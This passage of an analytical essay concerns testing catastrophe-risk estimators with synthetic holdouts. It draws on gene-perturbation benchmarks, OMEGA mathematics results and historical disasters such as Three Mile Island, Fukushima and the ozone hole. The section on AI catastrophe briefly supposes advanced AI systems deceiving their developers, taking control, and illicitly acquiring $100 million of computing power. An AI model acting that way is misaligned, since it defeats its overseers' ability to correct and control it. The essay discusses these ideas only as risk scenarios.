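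|---|---|---|---|
| GEARS (2023) | 0.713 | 0.454 | 0.308 |
| scBIG (2026) | 0.850 | 0.651 | 0.488 |
| DRIFT (2026) | 0.887 | 0.669 | 0.509 |

Both kinds of prediction have improved by similar amounts since GEARS, so the gap between them remains. For DRIFT, the gap is about 0.22 within the Norman data.

Compared with predicting no change at all, DRIFT removes 88% of the squared error on new pairs but only 43% on withheld single genes. Its errors are similar, at 0.0057 for the pairs and 0.0062 for the single genes, but activating two genes usually changes a cell much more than activating one. Predicting no change therefore gives an error of 0.0487 for the pairs and only 0.0108 for the single genes. In the RPE1 cells, which come from the retina, DRIFT removes 41% of the error on withheld genes.

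Ruan and colleagues describe the genes withheld in the middle column as entirely absent from training, but according to Bounoua and colleagues, only nine of the 26 test conditions in that split involve such a gene. In the others, a gene withheld on its own could still appear in a training pair. The RPE1 column is a cleaner test of unseen genes because all 384 test genes were absent from training, but its experiments used a different kind of cell and made genes less active instead of more. The comparison also omits the plain sum of single-gene effects, which did well in the other studies.

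### Why an unseen gene is not a complete surprise

A model can predict an unseen gene's effects better than chance because the gene resembles others, which is the second information condition for a new-step holdout. GEARS was built to use this resemblance. It connects each gene to others that biologists have found to take part in similar processes, and assumes that connected genes have similar effects. Roohani and colleagues note that its predictions are less reliable for genes with few connections.

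Mao and colleagues withheld single genes whose proteins were unlike those of the training genes and compared the results with a random holdout of the same size. The overlap between the predicted and measured lists of most affected genes fell by 23%. But the average squared error improved by about 10%, so a tester who looked only at that error would have concluded that the less familiar genes were easier to predict.

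Genes can also have similar effects for reasons largely unrelated to the particular gene. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) found that 46% of treated cells in the RPE1 data were in the resting and growth phase before DNA copying, compared with 25% of untreated cells. Many different treatments damage these cells' chromosomes, and the cells stop dividing in response. A model can therefore score well on an unseen gene just by predicting this common response.

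Across ten datasets, the average response to all the training genes correlated more strongly with the measured response to an unseen gene than the predictions of any of the three specialised models did. For pairs in which neither gene had been seen, a simple average beat the best model by 11%.

The plant has no equivalent of this common response. Most new cleaning fluids do nothing to the vessel and one destroys it, so an estimator that predicts the usual outcome will be far off for the dangerous fluid.

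### Moving objects in video

Artificial settings make it easier to control what is missing from the training data. In work that first appeared in 2024, Kang and colleagues trained video models on simulated objects that moved and collided according to the laws of classical mechanics. The models' predictions were nearly perfect on cases like those in training. Their predictions for new combinations of familiar elements improved as the researchers increased the scale of training. The models failed on values outside the training range, such as unfamiliar speeds, and Kang and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not be enough for the models to learn the underlying laws.

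The failure concerns range extrapolation, not an absent step, because the same laws govern fast and slow balls.

Newer video models are much more realistic, but *World Models* (2026), a survey from June, concludes that they still reproduce patterns such as falling objects and flowing liquids without enforcing physical laws. This conclusion is a general judgement about the field, and the survey did not repeat the two tests on newer models.

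### New methods in mathematics

The mathematics benchmark OMEGA, by Sun and colleagues, tests models on more complex problems, new combinations of skills, and "transformative" problems. In a transformative problem, the method that worked in training fails or becomes impractically long, so the solver needs a different one. For example, a model might learn to solve polynomial equations by listing fractions that could be solutions and trying each one. That method won't solve the test equation, but a substitution reduces it to a quadratic.

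In the main training experiments, the researchers took Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, and trained it on 1,000 problems for each setting by rewarding correct answers. The results differed sharply:

- **Greater complexity.** On one type of logic puzzle, the model's accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the difficulty it had trained on and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry the gains were 31 and 8 points.
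- **New combinations.** Accuracy on the separate skills rose strongly, but in almost all cases the model could not combine them.
- **New methods.** Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. On one type of problem, where the model had done unusually well before training, training made it worse.

These results are evidence about how a small model from 2024 generalises from narrow training, not about what today's leading systems can do in mathematics. OMEGA also tested four leading models from early 2025, but only on problems of increasing complexity.

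The combination test is harder than the pump chain because its problems require the solver to merge two skills, not just apply one after the other. For instance, finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials requires the solver to extend an idea about whole numbers to polynomials. By the standard used for the step table, this is a new way of joining familiar steps, so it needs its own label.

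The transformative problems also differ from a new-step holdout because a mathematics problem contains everything needed to work out the answer, even if the solver has never seen the method. A failure on OMEGA is therefore a failure of reasoning, whereas an estimator can miss the cleaning-fluid reaction despite perfect reasoning.

### Is the gap the same everywhere?

| Test | New combinations | What else was missing | Result when it was missing |
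|---|---|---|---|
| Genes (DRIFT) | Correlation of 0.887 | Single genes, some of them present in training pairs | Correlation of 0.669 |
| Genes (VCBench) | 23% wrong directions | Both genes | 36% wrong directions |
| Video physics | Improved with scale | Values beyond the training range | Failure |
| Mathematics | Little improvement | The method | Accuracy mostly near zero |

New combinations were easier in every row, but the gaps aren't comparable because the scores and the missing elements differ. In mathematics, the small model did better on harder versions of a familiar problem than on new combinations, while the video models showed the opposite pattern. So neither new combinations nor wider ranges are always harder, and a result in one field can't replace a test in another.

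The gene results also don't show whether the gap arises because the model learns poorly from its training data or because the data don't contain enough to predict the response for an unseen gene. The researchers score each prediction against the measured response, which corresponds to the true probability in a synthetic world. Nobody knows what the best prediction from the training data would have been, so a correlation of 0.5 might be poor or close to the limit.

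### Average responses and rare outcomes

All the gene scores above concern average responses or lists of affected genes. Bendidi and colleagues say their results mainly concern whole populations of cells and don't establish accurate predictions of how responses vary from cell to cell. Catastrophe prediction similarly concerns how individual plant-years differ, since the typical plant-year is uneventful.

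Rare outcomes would be hard to study with these datasets in any case. OCCAM's 111 test pairs had 28,921 cells in total, or about 260 each. If activating a pair put one cell in 10,000 into a dangerous state, the chance of finding at least one such cell among 260 would be about 3%. If one did turn up with 50 times the normal activity of some gene, it would raise that gene's average by about 19%, which would look like a modest increase in every cell.

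The worst outcomes may also be missing from the data. Roohani and colleagues give the example of two genes that each slow a cell's growth slightly but together kill it. A dead cell is unlikely to provide a usable RNA reading, so the measured cells would mostly be the survivors. Deleting the plant-years in which the vessel burst would leave the same gap in the data.

The video and mathematics tests don't involve small probabilities either. Each simulated collision has one correct outcome, and each mathematics problem has one correct answer.

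A gene experiment could come closer to catastrophe prediction by counting the cells that enter a rare state instead of averaging across all cells. Researchers would choose a recognisable state that cells survive, and have a model predict what share of cells would enter it after an untested pair of genes is activated. If the true share were one in 10,000, measuring it to within 10% would take about a million cells per pair.

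## Which real catastrophes each design stands in for

A score from a synthetic world is useful for a real decision only if the real catastrophe resembles the one the designer withheld. Past disasters are good practice for judging that resemblance, because documents written beforehand show what people already knew. Some disasters were new chains of familiar steps, like the pump chain. Others needed a step that nobody had observed or that nobody had modeled, like the reaction between the cleaning fluid and the scale.

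### A procedure for sorting catastrophes

1. Write down the steps from the first cause to the harm, at the level of detail at which people kept records at the time.
2. For each step, look for the earliest document in which someone reports observing it. Note where it happened and how strong it was. The date that counts is the date of the document, since an incident that nobody has reported can't inform anyone else.
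3. Set a cut-off, usually the day before the catastrophe. Ask whether an expert who had read everything available by then could have known about each step, either because someone had observed it or because established laws implied it.
4. Label the catastrophe the way a designer labels a holdout, with separate labels for a known step in a new place or beyond its observed range.

The third question is about what experts could have known, which may be more than the people in charge knew. It therefore helps to record whether the official risk analysis included each step. A step that is in the scientific literature but missing from the analysis counts as known but unmodelled.

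### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the feedwater that carries away its heat. The pressure in the cooling system rose and a relief valve opened, as designed, but stuck open. Coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. A gauge showed plenty of water in the pressuriser, the tank below the valve, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

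| Step | On record by | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Feedwater stops and the pressure rises | October 1977 | Davis-Besse plant, Ohio |
| The relief valve opens and sticks | October 1977 | Davis-Besse |
| The water level seems to rise as the pressure falls, which misleads the operators | April 1978 | An engineer's report to the manufacturer |
| Fuel without enough cooling melts | 1966 | Fermi 1 reactor, Michigan |

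Most of the chain of events at Three Mile Island had already happened on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant from the same manufacturer. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) catalogue of accident precursors attributes the stuck valve there to a missing relay and dates the plant's report to 7 October. Another NRC document shows that the pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty that day, gives his account in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, his crew cut back the emergency cooling, but they closed off the valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor had been running at only 9% of full power.

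Other warnings preceded the accident. Relief valves had already stuck open nine times at this manufacturer's plants, including once at Three Mile Island's second reactor, on 29 March 1978, after a fuse blew. The NRC catalogue dates the report of that incident to 27 June 1978.

An article from the American Nuclear Society puts more weight on what people didn't know. The plant's safety analysis did not cover very small leaks, and according to the article, it was not known at the time that a reactor with a stuck relief valve behaves quite differently from one with the small pipe breaks that the analysis did cover. This step was unmodelled, and the operators and whoever wrote the safety analysis seem not to have known about it. But the Davis-Besse crew had seen it happen 18 months earlier, and the engineer had asked in the report how operators would respond to it.

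Three Mile Island therefore belongs with the known-step holdouts, though it needs a range label because the reactor was near full power. It also has an interaction, because the stuck valve made the gauge misleading. The usual rate at which operators wrongly reduce cooling would have been far too low for this chain. The Davis-Besse records showed that interaction.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan from the power grid, and the emergency diesel generators started. The first large waves arrived about 46 minutes after the earthquake. The plant's defences could withstand a tsunami of up to 5.7 metres, but the waves were over 14 metres high. The water left the plant with only one working generator. Three reactors melted down, and hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded.

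The best-known precursor is the flood at the Blayais plant in France on the night of 27 December 1999. According to the IAEA's *Detailed Description of Relevant Operating Experience* (the IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency), a high tide and exceptional winds drove waves up the Gironde river and over the plant's platform, to a depth of about 30 cm in one corner. The water ran along underground galleries. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan adds that the plant lost one external power supply altogether and that two reactors also lost their main lines, but the diesel generators took over. EPTA's *Monitoring safety and security in nuclear installations* gives the incident's official rating as level 2 on the seven-level international scale. (EPTA reports that two of the four reactors shut down, while the Japanese society's account has all four shutting down.)

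Blayais showed that one storm could flood a nuclear plant and cut its power lines. It did not show a flood disabling the generators, but other incidents had come close:

- In October 1991, leaking seawater flooded a basement at Fukushima Daiichi itself and disabled an emergency generator.
- In March 2001, a reactor at Maanshan in Taiwan lost outside power and both of its emergency generators for about two hours.
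- In December 2004, the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded the seawater pumps of a plant near Chennai in India.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Report on Fukushima Daiichi NPP Precursor Events* (2014) covers precursors to the Fukushima accident. Hydrogen from damaged fuel had already burned at Three Mile Island.

That leaves the height of the wave. The plant had never faced a 14-metre tsunami, but one in 1896 had reached 38 metres further up the same coast of Japan. The wave was therefore a known step in a new place, like the rainfall in Dubai. It was also foreseeable at this site, because in 2008 the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. International Business Times reports that the IAEA later criticised the company for failing to act on the warnings it had.

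A good estimator would still have had to notice that the steps were not independent. Suppose each of two generators fails to start once in 50 attempts. If the failures were independent, both would fail once in 2,500 attempts, but a flood that fills their shared basement disables both almost every time. Multiplying the ordinary failure rates would make the chain look more than 2,000 times less likely than it was.

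### The Antarctic ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs, the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Models based on this process predicted slow, modest ozone loss. In 1984 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at 2% to 4% worldwide.

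On 16 May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third or more since the 1960s. No model had predicted anything like it, although a seasonal loss over Antarctica is not directly comparable with a worldwide average.

The models lacked a reaction that takes place on cloud particles. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is in two compounds that do not destroy ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. As gases, they hardly react with each other. But thin clouds form in the stratosphere in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, and the two compounds react quickly on the surface of the cloud particles and release chlorine. When the sun returns in spring, that chlorine destroys ozone. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed this explanation in 1986,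 and laboratory experiments confirmed the reaction in 1987.

The day before the *Nature* paper came out is a reasonable cut-off, although the hole had been growing for several years. Scientists already knew about the compounds, the clouds and the effect of free chlorine on ozone. By 1984, Rowland's laboratory had also noticed the two compounds reacting on the walls of its vessels, which hinted at the missing step. But nobody had measured the reaction on ice at stratospheric temperatures or included it in a model of the polar atmosphere. An expert using only the documented steps and their measured rates would have predicted the same small ozone loss as the models.

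The ozone hole therefore belongs with the new-step holdouts, in the version where the data contain something similar to the missing step. The wall reactions were a reason to give some probability to fast chemistry on clouds, but they were far from enough to calculate how much ozone that chemistry would destroy.

### The Castle Bravo nuclear test

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in a test called Castle Bravo. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout reached people on nearby atolls and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

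The fuel contained two forms of lithium. Lithium-6 absorbs a neutron and produces tritium, which takes part in fusion. The designers relied on this reaction and treated lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium, as nearly inert. But when a fast enough neutron hits lithium-7, the nucleus breaks up into tritium, helium and another neutron, so lithium-7 also added to the explosion.

Physicists in 1954 could have worked out from the masses of the particles that this reaction was possible. The neutron needs at least 2.8 million electronvolts of energy, and neutrons from fusion with tritium have about 14 million. But they would have needed an experiment to find out how often the reaction occurs. Much of the relevant work was secret, so it is hard to establish whether anyone had measured that rate well by February 1954.

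The safe label is therefore "unmodelled step, possibly unknown". If a good measurement existed, an estimator with access to it would have faced a known-step problem. Without one, an estimator could have inferred from known laws that the step was possible, but its probability would have remained very uncertain. A new-step holdout can reproduce the case without a measurement by giving the estimator the energies of a reaction but no record of its rate.

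### Perfect storms and black swans

Risk analysts make a similar distinction between "perfect storms" and "black swans". *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”* (Paté-Cornell, 2012) separates the two terms, which people often use interchangeably. A perfect storm is a rare conjunction of things that people understand. The name comes from a storm off New England in October 1991, when several familiar weather systems combined and did far more damage than they would have done one after another. A black swan comes from a gap in basic knowledge. Paté-Cornell thinks true black swans are very rare, and objects to managers using both terms as excuses for waiting until an accident happens.

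She links the images to two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness with known probabilities, such as the next roll of a fair die. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about the probabilities, as with a die that may be loaded. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell (2025) recommends the same multiplication rule as for the pump chain and warns that treating the events as independent can lead to badly underestimating the danger.

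Known-step holdouts correspond fairly well to perfect storms, and new-step holdouts to black swans. The two designs match the two kinds of uncertainty less closely. For example, the chain in which the pump also runs the emergency cooling has only familiar steps, but if the interaction can't be inferred from the records, the uncertainty about it is epistemic.

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, uses "black swan" more broadly, for any extreme event that is surprising given someone's knowledge. His *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (2015) divides these events into three types. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), to which he was a main contributor, illustrates the types with a man who drinks from a water container that turns out to hold poison.

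| Aven's type | Example | Closest design |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown unknown: nobody knows of it | A new kind of virus | New-step holdout |
| Unknown known: others know of it, but the analyst doesn't | John's analyst has never heard of this poison, though specialists have | Depends on the estimator's training data |
| Known, but judged to have a negligible probability | The analyst considers the poison and rules it out | Usually a known-step holdout |

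Haugen and Vinnem (2015) find this too broad and argue for limiting the term to unknown unknowns, because the wider definition misleads risk management. Krausmann and Necci (2021), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, agree, partly because the second type would need an objective threshold for which knowledge counts as available to everyone. Without one, a company that hadn't read about earlier accidents could call any accident unforeseeable.

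This is a good objection when the question is who is to blame. It matters less for testing an estimator, because the training data determine what counts as known. If the Davis-Besse reports are in the data, Three Mile Island is a known-step problem for that estimator, and if they are missing, part of the chain is unseen.

Aven's third type is a reason to run known-step holdouts even if true black swans are rare. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association gives the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster as an example. Blowouts were a familiar risk, but this one combined a misread pressure test, missed signs of fluid entering the well, a system that couldn't divert the gas and a cutting valve that failed to seal the pipe. The association notes that risk analyses usually miss such combinations or rate them as too unlikely to matter. An estimator that misses or underrates them in the same way would fail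 a known-step holdout.

The association also describes a belief that doesn't fit neatly into any of the three types. Until about 1960, experts wrongly accepted that natural gas couldn't explode in the open air, and experiments seemed to confirm this because they used too little gas. A cloud must reach a critical size to sustain a detonation, and later trials with larger volumes did produce explosions. In the holdouts, this corresponds to range extrapolation across a threshold, as with the steel that softens at 100 °C. More experiments with small volumes would only have made people more confident in the wrong answer.

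### Does hindsight make everything a recombination?

Once investigators have explained a disaster, each step sounds familiar. In Krausmann and Necci's summary of Nassim Taleb's definition, a "black swan" is outside normal expectations, has a major impact and looks predictable afterwards. Taleb, who popularised the term, warns in a 2004 Edge essay that this hindsight bias keeps people from learning properly from the past. Three Mile Island and Fukushima may look like chains of known steps only because we know how they ended.

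The procedure reduces this problem by requiring dated documents, such as an October 1977 report of a stuck valve, instead of accepting plausible stories about what engineers must have known. It also doesn't classify every catastrophe as a recombination. The ozone hole is as well understood today as Three Mile Island, but no document from before the cut-off gave a measured rate for one of its steps.

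Dated documents don't completely remove hindsight, because the sorter still knows which documents to look for. One remedy is to mix real disasters with invented ones, describe them all in the same style, and ask people who don't recognise the real ones to sort them using only earlier documents. If they find precursors just as easily for the invented disasters, a precursor shows that the steps leading to a disaster were known, but gives no reason to think anyone could have picked out that sequence in advance.

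The sequence of known steps that leads to a catastrophe would often be hard to pick out in advance. A plant with 100 known steps has about 94 million possible sequences of four different steps. Most make no causal sense, but even if only one in 10,000 did, that would leave over 9,000 to consider. Showing that every step was known therefore falls well short of showing that someone should have predicted the catastrophe.

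Hindsight also affects the evidence that black swans are rare. Krausmann and Necci cite a review of 68 incidents in the process industries, all of which involved some failure to follow established safety practices. They also cite a review of 50 events over 25 years, whose author considered none of them black swans. But both reviewers classified the events after the investigations. A plant can break established rules and run into a new reaction on the same day, so finding a broken rule doesn't show that every step in the accident was already known.

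Even if the second review was right that none of its 50 events was a black swan, the true share could be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A share that small could still account for much of the harm if the events with new steps were the worst ones. A low rate in chemical plants, where companies have decades of experience, also would not show that new steps are rare in a young technology.

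### Is an AI catastrophe like an asteroid strike?

The procedure assumes people can agree on the steps, which is easier after a disaster than before one. In 2026, people who write about AI risk argued over whether anyone can give a meaningful probability for a catastrophe caused by AI when nothing like it has happened.

One side compared the risk from AI to an asteroid impact. If the inhabitants of a planet that has never had an impact saw a moon-sized object heading straight for them, they could still judge their chance of extinction, because they could work out the consequences from physics and geology. By the same argument, people already know enough about algorithms, economics and politics for a sufficiently careful reasoner to settle most of the disagreement about AI, though actual people may get it wrong.

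The other side accepted the point about asteroids but denied that AI is similar. Everyone agrees on how an asteroid causes damage, and each new observation of its path refines the estimated chance of a hit. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism. One account may predict that advanced systems will deceive their developers and take control, while another predicts that institutions will keep them in check. If both accounts fit everything observed so far equally well, more observations of the same kind can't show which is right.

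The disagreement comes down to how much the evidence separates the two accounts. In Bayesian terms,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one account than under the other. Suppose one person starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the dangerous account and another with 1 to 9. If the ratio is exactly 1, they will disagree as much in ten years as they do today. But if each month's evidence favours the dangerous account by a ratio of just 1.1, four years of it multiply the odds by about 97. The doubter would then put the odds at nearly 11 to 1, so both would think the dangerous account very likely.

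The sceptical side also replied that the two people may disagree about which way the evidence points. If a new AI system finds many security flaws in software, one may see a growing danger and the other a useful tool for defence, so their odds would move apart.

The catastrophe in a synthetic world may not be the same kind of event as a real existential catastrophe. Some definitions of an existential catastrophe require a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and no finite period of observation can confirm that a loss is permanent. The designer of a synthetic world has to avoid these definitions because the program must be able to check whether the catastrophe has occurred.

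Both arguments are sound under their own assumptions. The sceptical argument describes plants A and B, whose records are identical by design. Real accounts of AI rarely match this closely, and when they make different predictions about the next few years, evidence can distinguish between them. The asteroid argument works where people agree on the mechanism and can measure its inputs. That is true of some steps in AI scenarios but doubtful for others, so it seems better to classify each scenario separately than to give "AI catastrophe" a single label.

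Even a step already observed may need a "new place" label. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers fit AI systems to data instead of building them from a blueprint, and that watching a system in the laboratory probably won't show with certainty how it will behave elsewhere.

The sceptics also proposed that people with rival accounts agree in advance on an observable event that would have to come before the catastrophe, and on how each of them would update their views if it happened. One suggested event was an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing power. Such an event would be similar to the stuck relief valves, which were worth counting because engineers could agree on what they might lead to.

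### What a known-step score supports

Any catastrophe either includes a new step or doesn't. If we count only the first catastrophe in a given year, the two cases can't overlap, so

total risk = risk from chains of known steps + risk from chains with a new step.

A good score on known-step holdouts is evidence about the first term only. Suppose an estimator puts the risk of an action at 0.00002 a year, and its known-step scores suggest that it is usually within 20% of the right answer. The first term is then probably between 0.000016 and 0.000024. If the second term is 0.00004, the total is about 0.00006, above the guardrail's limit of one in 20,000 (0.00005). The guardrail would still allow the action, because the estimate covers only the first term and is below the limit.

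The four historical cases include both recombined known causes and unseen causes. An excellent score on known steps would have been a reason to trust an estimator's figure for a stuck valve in 1979, but not the same estimator's forecast for ozone in 1984, even though that forecast would have been based on well-measured reactions.

The score may not cover all of the first term either. In a holdout, the tester names the chain and asks for its probability, but in real use the estimator or its user has to think of the chain first. If the chains they think of make up only 60% of the known-step risk, even perfect estimates will leave out the other 40%. A tester can measure this omission separately by asking for the probability of any burst, without saying how it might happen.

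Estimating the second term requires separate evidence, such as new-step holdouts or the rate of past surprises (the basis of Good–Turing estimation). Both give only a rough figure for a real catastrophe, but omitting the term is the same as assuming it is zero.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg make a more general version of this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Their subject is very low risk estimates, such as those for physics experiments that might conceivably destroy the Earth. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

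P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A risk report usually gives only P(X | A), the risk if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a 0.001 chance of being wrong, and the risk is 0.001 if it is. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001001,

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the calculated risk, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. For the two terms to be equal, the chance of a mistake would have to be about one in a million, and few arguments are that reliable.

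The effect is much smaller when the calculated risk is larger. If the pump chain's 0.0001 had a 1% chance of being wrong, with a risk of 0.001 in that case, the total would be about 0.00011, only 9% higher. Like the catch-all hypothesis, the correction depends on guesses. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and sometimes the mistake makes the risk look too high.

This second term covers more than the risk from new steps. An argument can also fail because of an arithmetical error, a bad measurement or a missed interaction between known steps. Known-step holdouts can reveal some of these faults, so a good score should lower P(not A). Suppose 0.0006 of the 0.001 chance of error came from combining known steps badly and 0.0004 from missing steps. Even if testing removed the first part, the second would leave a risk of 0.0004 × 0.001 = 0.0000004, which is 400 times the calculated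 risk of one in a billion.

### Incomplete lists in nuclear risk analysis

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem since they began calculating the risk of a meltdown. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full analysis for US reactors, estimated the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. It also pointed out that no list of accident sequences can be complete in a mathematical sense. An analyst can at best show, with reasonable assurance, that the missing sequences add little to the risk.

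Later guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission separates uncertainty about completeness from uncertainty about the model and about its input values. It distinguishes two kinds of gap.

The first is something that analysts know about but have left out, such as floods in an analysis that covers only equipment failures. Analysts can often put an upper limit on the risk it adds. If floods above a certain height come once in 100,000 years, and an analyst assumes that they all melt the core, those floods add at most 0.00001 core melts a year. Smaller floods would need their own limit. The limit is only as reliable as the estimate of flood frequency, so experience like the flood at Blayais matters. According to ASNR's *Complementary safety assessments french nuclear safety*, that flood led the French to reassess the maximum water level that the protection of their nuclear sites has to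 allow for.

The second sort of gap is a sequence that nobody has thought of. Nobody can put a limit on its frequency, so the guidance relies on safety margins, monitoring and several independent layers of protection. A strong containment building, for example, can hold back radioactive material whatever caused the fuel to melt. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they compared similarly combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for the events they consider unacceptable. They doubt that developers can yet offer comparable guarantees for advanced AI, because nobody understands its internal workings well enough.

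Near misses provide a partial check on the list. For each recorded incident, an analyst estimates the chance that it would have gone on to damage the core, adds up these chances and divides by the number of reactor-years. Ten incidents with a 1% chance each, over 400 reactor-years, would give

10 × 0.01 / 400 = 0.00025 per reactor-year.

A 1982 study used this method on US incidents from 1969 to 1979 and estimated a frequency of 0.0017 to 0.0045 per reactor-year, at least 30 times the 1975 figure. Much of that came from three events, including Three Mile Island, and reviewers from the nuclear industry argued the result was far too high. The method can detect a sequence nobody had listed, but only if it has at least started somewhere. There would be no near misses to count before the first use of lithium-7 in a bomb or a new cleaning fluid in a vessel.
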